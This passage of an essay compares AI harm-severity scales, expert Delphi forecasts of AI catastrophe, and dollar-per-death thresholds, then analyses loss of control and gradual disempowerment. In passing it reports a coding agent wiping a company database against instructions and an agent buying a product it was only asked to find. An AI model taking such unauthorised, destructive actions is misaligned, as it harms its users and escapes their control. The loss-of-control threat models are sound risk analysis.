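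Level 6 begins at about 6 percent of humanity and has no upper limit in the table. Extending the rule by one more step would set the limit at 117 billion deaths, 14 times the number of people alive. Extinction therefore gets the same score as a war that kills 500 million people, although it would kill 16 times as many and leave nobody to rebuild. Britain's Register likewise gives a single score to all death tolls from 1,000 upwards. Anyone who shared Parfit's view of extinction would want a separate seventh level for it.

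Most of the dollar figures are the number of deaths multiplied by $10 million. At level 4, 40,000 deaths would come to $400 billion, so the printed $40 billion is probably a mistake. The examples also fit the higher figure better, since Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage, is at level 3, and one of the sample scenarios for level 4 costs $500 billion. (The unemployment figure for level 5, 15,000 people, must also be wrong, because level 4 requires 12 million.) At level 6, $10 million per death would come to $5 quadrillion, more than all the world's wealth, so the lower figure is presumably deliberate.

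California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion both fall in level 2, the same level as the plane crash. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths begins in level 3.

To estimate likelihood, the assessor breaks a scenario into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 10 percent chance that someone then misuses it, and a 4 percent chance that the misuse kills at least 700 people. The scenario then has a 1 in 500 chance, which puts it in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The workbook combines the two levels into a risk score from 0 to 9. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they keep the highest estimate. The summary shows the worst scenario for each group of abilities instead of an average.

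Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for unprecedented events will be imprecise and that another team might not reproduce them exactly. They argue that rough bands with written reasons are still a better basis for decisions than merely stating that a disaster is plausible, and that choosing the right question often matters more than answering it well. This is a good defence of using the method to rank dangers and find weak steps in an argument. It is less convincing for a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough, because always keeping the highest estimate raises the result by an unknown amount.

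### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a five-level scale to collect forecasts. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and had either worked on AI risks for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 participants completed all three.

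The study covered 24 risks. Participants rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how much harm they expected within five years. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

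The scale describes each level for ten kinds of harm. Four of them show how it works.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | A contained leak of basic data at most |
| 2, minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference | Up to 1,000 people's data |
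| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Up to 1 million people's data |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | An authoritarian takeover | More than 1 million people's data, or widespread surveillance |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | A total surveillance state |

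In the business-as-usual scenario, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These are the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity, 1–5 | Chance of catastrophic harm | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
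| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With precautions, environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent.

Average severity is the less useful of the two measures because it gives the step from level 4 to level 5 the same weight as the step from 1 to 2. False information scores almost the same as dangerous capabilities on average, yet the experts thought it much less likely to be catastrophic. The chances of catastrophe are better for comparing risks, but they can't be added together, partly because the risks can overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both of the first two rows. With 18 risks that each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least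 one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent, but 10 percent if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for a combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

The experts disagreed considerably about severity, especially about how much probability to give the worst level. Saeri and colleagues didn't test for consensus on severity because each answer was a probability distribution rather than a single rating. The experts also each picked up to three main concerns, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 percent of lists.

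The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus when at least 90 percent of ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most were at the median. The experts reached consensus in 81 percent of the cases where they rated a group extremely vulnerable to a risk, but in only 14 percent of those where they rated it moderately vulnerable. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

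There are reasons to think these high percentages are overestimates. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that such specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. But the participants answered before the break-ins of 2026, and might have given higher estimates afterward.

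Forecasting tournaments produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, but these were for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. The difference in threshold could account for most of the gap. If the chance of a disaster were inversely proportional to its death toll, as in an F–N curve with *a* = 1, a 20 percent chance of a million deaths would correspond to a 0.025 percent chance of 800 million. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow that pattern, and many of the experts may not have been thinking of deaths.

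### How many dollars to a death

The catastrophic level on the Delphi scale, level 5, begins at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but six experts who tried out the survey pointed out this was too low, and Saeri and colleagues raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is now too large for level 4 and too small for level 5.

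The threshold for catastrophic harm may still be too low. Anterola and colleagues assume that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, which comes to $2.5 trillion over the study's five years. It is unclear from the level descriptions whether losses from separate incidents should be added together. If they should, an expert who attributed 4 percent of cybercrime losses, or $100 billion, to AI would be predicting catastrophic harm without expecting a single large attack.

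Any scale on which a harm can qualify by either deaths or dollar losses implies an exchange rate between the two, as California's and OpenAI's thresholds do. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $13 million. US agencies use such values to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The value is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

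| Threshold | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
| SB 53 | 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| *Department of Transportation* | *One death prevented* | | *About $13 million* |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
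| Wisakanto and colleagues, level 3 | 700 dead | $7 billion | $10 million |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, upper amount | 10 million dead | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, level 4 | 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, level 5 | 1 million dead | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The highest rate is 1,000 times the lowest. California's rate is close to the official value only if all the casualties die. If a serious injury were a tenth as bad as a death, 51 injuries would be worth about $66 million, far below the $1 billion threshold for property damage.

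OpenAI's rate makes financial harm unusually hard to count as severe. At $13 million per death, a cyberattack that cost $50 billion would be as bad as one that killed about 3,800 people, but only the deaths would meet the company's definition. The top level of the Delphi scale has the opposite problem. A loss of $100 billion counts as "catastrophic" even though it corresponds to about 7,700 deaths, and the physical threshold is 130 times higher, at a million deaths. This affects how to read the main result. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many systems of risk governance, which is plainly true of a million deaths but much less obvious for $100 billion in losses spread over the whole world.

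Two points favour a higher rate for disasters than the official $13 million, which gives OpenAI some support. People choose how much to pay for a slightly safer car assuming that society will carry on around them, but a million deaths at once would also break up families, firms and public services. Money is also easier to replace than people. People in poorer countries have less to spend on safety, so a worldwide average would be lower and might be nearer Bostrom and Ćirković's $1 million. But a scale that used local incomes would treat a death in Malawi as less severe than one in Switzerland, and few governments could defend that in public.

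An explicit rate would also let a framework add different harms together. An attack that killed 30 people and destroyed $600 million of property would meet neither of California's thresholds. At $13 million per death, its total harm would be $990 million, equivalent to about 76 deaths, which is worse than an attack that killed 51 people and damaged no property.

### Harms with no natural unit

People regularly pay for safety, which provides evidence for how to convert deaths into dollars, but there is no comparable evidence for the dollar value of a rigged election.

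Saeri and colleagues describe harm to democracy in stages, from slight irregularities to permanent authoritarian rule. The stages ignore the size of the country, so an authoritarian takeover in Iceland would be rated as severe as one in India. For privacy, they mostly count the people affected. A company that leaked the personal data of two million customers would reach level 4, the same level as an attack that killed 100,000 people. Leaks that large are fairly common, unlike attacks that deadly, so an expert thinking mainly about privacy would put far more probability on level 4 than one thinking about deaths.

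The harms grouped at the top level are even more uneven. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. Such rule, which Ord would call an existential catastrophe, shares the top level with a financial loss that the world economy could absorb within a year or two. Unlike some other scales, this one has no separate measure of permanence.

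The scale by Wisakanto and colleagues has no column for rights, elections or privacy. It describes social disruption in words, from large protests at level 1 to the collapse of civilization at level 6, and puts martial law at level 3, alongside 700 deaths. An AI system that helped a government abolish elections without provoking riots would be hard to place. One of the sample scenarios for level 5 involves unprecedented social control and oppression, so Wisakanto and colleagues clearly want such harms to count, but the assessor has to decide how much weight to give them. Their examples also pair the Iraq War with Brexit, presumably because of Brexit's economic cost, though many people would object to the pairing.

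The Delphi study included the welfare of AI systems among its 24 risks, but none of its ten categories of harm covered harm to AI systems or animals. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the human rights category for this risk, which many found difficult. The researchers left the results for this risk out of their charts and warned that the low ratings didn't mean it was unimportant.

One participant also noted that even the number of deaths attributed to a tool depends on the baseline. Doctors often estimate kidney function with a formula that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so these patients are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The participant guessed that this might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. But without the formula, some of the same patients would need an expensive blood test that their insurance might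 not cover. The participant was therefore unsure whether to attribute all of those deaths to the formula or only the excess over the alternative. OpenAI fixes the baseline in advance by comparing with the tools of 2021, and Anterola and colleagues do so by subtracting the harm in a world without AI.

Saeri and colleagues defend their scale mainly on practical grounds. They argue that experts can't compare 24 very different risks without a common measure, and that leaving out rights and democracy would have ignored harms that matter. They adapted the best existing scales they could find, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the researcher Simon Mylius, and revised the result after testing it. They also argue that some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale covers so much.

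It is right to include these harms, because a scale with only deaths and dollars would miss them. The weakness is that the study reports one probability for everything at the top level. A separate probability for a million deaths would have shown how much of the 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks concerned mass killing and how much concerned money. Asking for it would have lengthened an already long survey, since the average participant had expertise in about eight risks and rated each one twice, but it could have replaced some of the questions about 14 industries.

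Saeri and colleagues suggest another Delphi study to agree on what belongs at each level. Specialists could check whether the descriptions are clear and the levels are in a sensible order. However, they have no special authority on how many deaths are as bad as the loss of a democracy, and the experts themselves judged the general public to be among the most vulnerable. Estimates of the value of a statistical life are based on ordinary people's choices, and researchers could similarly survey a representative sample of people on how deaths compare with lost rights.

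## Permanent and gradual harm: losing control of AI

Counting the deaths in one event works worst as a measure of harm for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down the AI systems they depend on. Unlike a poisoning, which has a date and a number of victims, loss of control can happen over decades without killing anyone. Whether people can ever regain control may matter most.

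The leading definitions differ on how bad a loss of control has to be. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent recently wiped a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing. Read literally, only the first definition covers this case, because people regained control easily.

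Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. They propose treating loss of control as a matter of degree.

### Two axes and three degrees

The first axis is severity, which covers how many people an event affects and how badly. The second is persistence, the difficulty of interrupting the harm. That includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting whatever it has already set off. Together the axes give three degrees:

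- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Examples are the wiped database and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

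The line between the first two is at $1.4 billion. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. They chose the highest of the department's economic thresholds; the threshold for floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million.

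The upper line on their graph marks existential catastrophe, for which they cite Ord, so the top corner uses his benchmark. They found no numerical version of this benchmark in the literature and drew the line for illustration only. The middle degree of harm ranges from $1.4 billion to their own estimate for extinction, which is almost 400,000 times as much.

### Pricing the end of the world

To see which degree researchers usually have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. They kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to price. For some they borrowed an existing estimate of a similar disaster, and for others they did a rough calculation of their own. They then converted the cost into a score:

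Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, the lower line scores 62, and $550 trillion scores 100. Ten of the 12 scenarios appear below, with scores calculated from the formula.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals billions of dollars | The amount in the scenario | $3 billion | 64 |
| An AI email assistant slowly makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among US adults | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
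| AI systems black out parts of Europe and the United States | 5–15 percent of electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
| AI-directed forces clash in Southeast Asia | Lost trade in a war over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | The cost of Covid | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| An engineered virus kills 25–35 percent of humanity | $50,000 per death | $120 trillion | 96 |
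| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Average of two methods | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. None fell below the lower threshold, so Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers don't use "loss of control" for small mishaps. This evidence is weak because people who write about AI disasters naturally choose large ones, and because 28 other scenarios were excluded when nobody could estimate their harm.

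A more basic problem with the scores is that both axes use the same number. The published scenarios contain little detail about persistence, so Stix and colleagues used each cost estimate twice. They argue that harms which take longer to stop usually cost more, and that the two measures are roughly equivalent for these 12 cases. But this puts every scenario on a diagonal line, so the second axis adds no information. If the axes were scored separately, a chemical release that killed 5,000 people in an hour and then dispersed would score high on severity and low on persistence, while a harmless computer worm that nobody could remove for ten years would score low on severity and high on persistence.

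Persistence also differs from permanence. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes as they fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. A country might stop an attack within a day and never recover from it. But their strict category, in the top corner, requires that recovery be impossible, which the persistence axis does not measure.

The extinction figure is the average of $600 trillion, from an earlier calculation that valued a life at $50,000, and $487 trillion, the world's total wealth. At the official US value of $13 million per life, a disaster that killed 42 million people would cost as much as extinction does in Stix and colleagues' estimate. Even at their $50,000 per life, the death of 99 percent of humanity would score 99, one point below the death of everyone, which almost eliminates the gap Parfit saw between those two outcomes.

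Some of this matters little for a rough sorting into three groups. The estimate for one scenario, in which a security system paralyses American infrastructure, runs from $1.3 trillion to $25.4 trillion, and the scenario falls in the bounded group at either end. Stix and colleagues call the graph experimental and invite better methods. But the dollar measure can't be fixed to capture the loss of control itself. Two of the four extinction scenarios came from arguments about the permanent disempowerment of humanity, of which extinction was one possible form. Stix and colleagues priced that form and left disempowerment as such out of the report because it was too uncertain for their method. If people lost all influence over their future while the economy doubled, the formula would record no cost.

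### What separates a catastrophe from an existential outcome

Three conditions replace the single scale in the work of Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* A civilization-scale catastrophe falls short of an existential outcome only if all three hold:

1. Humans survive.
2. They keep, or can restore, enough organization, technology and institutions for a viable civilization. It need not resemble the present one.
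3. They keep, or can recover, meaningful influence over where civilization goes.

| Imagined outcome | Survivors | Recoverable capacity | Recoverable agency | Existential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills five billion people, and the rest rebuild over 400 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A few million people survive but can never rebuild more than villages | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Ten billion people live comfortably but can never again change what AI systems decide | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
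| Everyone dies | No | No | No | Yes |

The third outcome involves no deaths or financial loss. Ord's view of it as existential is less certain than the table suggests, because his unrecoverable dystopia has "little or no value" and the people in this outcome are comfortable. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that classifying it requires judging which kinds of influence matter, and whose. They treat loss of agency as existential only if it is permanent and extensive enough to drastically curtail humanity's potential. Letting an AI system run the power grid would not count if people could take back control.

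They also divide the total risk into two parts. Let *Q* be the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent losses once a civilization-scale catastrophe has happened. Then

Existential risk = Pr(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + Pr(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

They give no estimates, but invented numbers show why the second term matters. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and *Q* is 95 percent, the first term is 0.5 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe, the total is 1.5 percent, and two-thirds of it comes from futures without a catastrophe. A framework that covers only catastrophes counts the second term as zero.

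*Q* is also hard to estimate from its parts. Suppose that, after a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding each of the three losses is 90 percent. The chance of avoiding all three is 73 percent if the losses are independent, but it could be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent depending on how much they overlap.

### Recognizing a permanent loss

Extinction is permanent, but nobody would be left to record it. After either of the other two losses, the survivors would have to judge whether they could still recover. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against inferring permanence from time alone, since a society that has not recovered after a century might still recover later. A low estimated chance of recovery doesn't prove permanence either.

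A calculation supports them. Suppose observers of a collapse think that recovery either is impossible or has a 1 percent chance each year, and that these two possibilities are equally likely. If a hundred years pass without recovery, they should raise their probability that the loss is permanent from 50 percent to only 73 percent.

The moment when people lose control of AI may also be hard to identify, especially in advance, so Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem". The damage could come years later, when it is too late to prevent it.

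Anyone who claims that a harm is permanent therefore has to explain why it can't realistically be reversed. This is more useful than waiting to see whether it is, because people can check the ways of reversing it while they still exist. They can ask whether a government could still replace the system, and whether anyone still knows how to do the work without it. A hospital that has kept its paper procedures, and staff who know them, could go back to them in a day, but one that dismissed those staff ten years ago might need years of training first.

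This suggests that the time people would need to reverse their dependence (days, years, generations or never) would be a better second axis than the cost of a harm. The axis would have to describe what a society can still do, since every individual death is permanent and would otherwise be rated "never". The estimates would be rough, but an official could make them before anything went wrong. A framework should label any rating of "never" as a forecast.

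### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most accounts of existential risk from AI involve a sudden catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis and traces it partly to Ord, who wrote that he meant catastrophe in the usual sense of "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in total. Taken strictly, his wording would exclude a gradual decline into a permanent dystopia, although he otherwise classifies existential catastrophes by their outcome. A framework that borrows his definition should state whether it includes catastrophes that happen gradually.

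Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. In the decisive case, one superintelligent system reaches nearly every part of society and causes harm that escalates quickly. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each damage one area, such as finance or the news, and the effects spread between areas and make one another worse.

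Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are full of security holes, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, rioting follows, nobody believes official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

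Investigators using an incident-based rule would certainly notice that cyberattack but would still misjudge the danger. Suppose that a society can absorb a shock of up to 100 units and that each of 40 smaller disruptions lowers this limit by 2. The limit is then 20, and a shock of 25, which the society could have absorbed at the start, causes collapse. Investigators would blame the final shock, although the 40 earlier disruptions, each too small to report, had made it fatal. In Ord's terms, each disruption was an existential risk factor.

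### Disempowerment without a trigger

Losing control of AI may not require a triggering event. Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025, argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because these institutions depend on them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and voters. As AI systems replace people in these roles, the institutions lose their reason to respond to human interests. The conference version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), gives the example of a state that is funded by taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the result would be global and permanent, and could plausibly end in extinction. In their view, making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

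The argument is easier to test against the rules in a single country, with invented numbers.

1. Each year AI takes over 5 percent of the paid work that people still do. Half of it has gone after about 14 years and 90 percent after 45. The economy grows throughout.
2. Income tax shrinks along with wages, and the government replaces it with taxes on AI companies. It comes to depend on those companies more than on its citizens.
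3. Officials let AI systems draft budgets and decide benefit claims, because the systems make fewer mistakes. People keep the right to overrule them, but the officials who knew how to do the work retire.
4. AI systems produce most news and entertainment, and people find it harder to agree on a complaint and organize around it.
5. A party wins an election by promising to restore human control. Its ministers discover that they can't pay pensions or keep the lights on without the systems, and they drop the promise. So does every later government.

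At the end, people still vote and most live well. If no government can ever reverse the arrangement, the people of that country have permanently lost their agency. If this happened everywhere, the outcome would count as existential under Sienicki and Sienicki's third condition. Yet it is hard to find a step at which any existing rule would apply.

| Rule or definition | Result |
|---|---|
| California's catastrophic risk | No casualties, no damaged property and no single incident |
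| OpenAI's severe harm (2025) | No deaths or grave injuries; workers lose wages, but the economy as a whole gains |
| Serious incidents under EU law | Perhaps some breaches of fundamental rights, each reported separately |
| The *Playbook*'s cost estimate | No net cost to score |
| Anthropic's catastrophic risk | The end result is an existential threat, but no step marks the point for action |

Google DeepMind's research on severe harm would miss it too, since the company leaves structural risks to other institutions.

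Monitoring only the yearly change would not help much either. People's share of all paid work falls by five percentage points in the first year but by only half a point in the forty-fifth, so the problem would seem to be easing as the country approached the point of no return.

Gradual harm can also escape governments' attention. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar future around 2049, in which elections continue and representatives approve what algorithms recommend. In that scenario, governments respond to sectors close to visible collapse while people's economic role slowly declines. A harm threshold based on incidents could make this worse, because officials would use it to decide which emergencies deserve their time.

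### Would people let it happen?

This route is speculative, and critics doubt that societies would be so passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that slows the process, such as strikes, protest movements, new laws and open conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the machine-breakers were.

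Jedlička also expects the European Union, with its stronger employment protection, and China, with its tight political control, to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways from the United States. That makes a permanent global loss less likely, since a country that kept its institutions working could show others how to recover.

This is the best objection to the smooth curve in step 1, which no real society would follow for 45 years. It gives less reason to doubt where the curve ends. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Resistance also works best while employers and governments need the people who are resisting, and gradual disempowerment is about the loss of that leverage. Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues deal with revolt too briefly, by assuming that AI-assisted security forces would contain it. He expects the anticipation of advanced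 AI to cause major social conflict, which might pass a harm threshold even if the loss of control that provoked it had not.

Another reason for doubt is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is evidence that harm can spread around the world, but the world largely recovered, so it isn't evidence that recovery is impossible.

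A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *Gradual Disempowerment* accepted the mechanism but thought it more likely to concentrate power in a few humans, or in plainly misaligned AI systems, than to disempower everyone. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would also meet Ord's definition, but the expected outcome affects what to measure. Humans would still make the decisions under a dictator, so an indicator of human involvement would stay high even though nearly everyone had lost their say.

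Others hope that each person could have an AI representative defend their interests. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors answered that even perfectly loyal representatives might not solve collective action problems. In the example above, each company's loyal adviser could correctly recommend replacing the staff, and the tax base would still shrink. Representatives that could negotiate binding agreements with one another might do better, but nobody knows whether they would.

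### Rules for a harm without an event

The practical objection is that nobody can enforce a rule when there is no event to investigate and no one to hold responsible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) supports this premise by describing gradual loss of control as caused by many agents, with no single defining event. It places much of the remedy "downstream", in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met, which a developer cannot address by testing a model. A frontier safety framework is therefore the wrong place for most of these rules.

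To track accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks building up across many banks. She would keep central oversight for the most advanced AI systems. She answers the objection that such a complex process is impossible to track by arguing that the complexity is a reason to build the monitoring and test it with simulations. But she does not set the critical thresholds, and she acknowledges that researchers still have to find the warning signs.

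Finding them is urgent because people may not notice the decline until they have already given up their authority. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) discusses this problem in armed forces. It calls for a formal definition of disempowerment, which researchers could then use to look for it in data collected over many years, as in long-term medical studies.

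A formal definition does exist for one person who relies on an AI adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index that compares two amounts, both judged by the person's original goals:

Disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can now expect to achieve

Suppose someone could have reached 70 points out of 100 without the adviser. If they can now expect 85, the index is −15 and the advice has helped. If they can expect only 55, the index is 15 and the advice has harmed them. The index therefore separates help from harm, which a measure of how much people use AI can't do. It has two serious limits, though. Nobody can observe what a person would have achieved alone, and the model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants. A culture shaped by AI systems might affect people mainly by changing what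 they want. Adding up the index for everyone also wouldn't measure collective power, since people could each get what they want from an adviser and still be unable to change a law.

Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities also include distinguishing AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, finding tipping points, and measuring which remedies work. Without that distinction, simple indicators are ambiguous. If officials overturn 1 percent of an AI system's decisions, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped checking. The share of government revenue that comes from wages is easier to interpret, but it could fall even in a country whose citizens had secured a generous and well-protected share of AI profits.

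Testing whether reliance on AI can be reversed avoids some of this ambiguity, and tests can be scheduled even though the harm has no clear date. A law could require each ministry to run its essential services without its AI systems for one week a year and publish what failed. A ministry might pass only because other ministries were still using their AI systems, so the government would sometimes have to test several together. If pensions went unpaid during a test, a regulator would know what had failed and which department was responsible, and there would be time to rebuild the missing skills.
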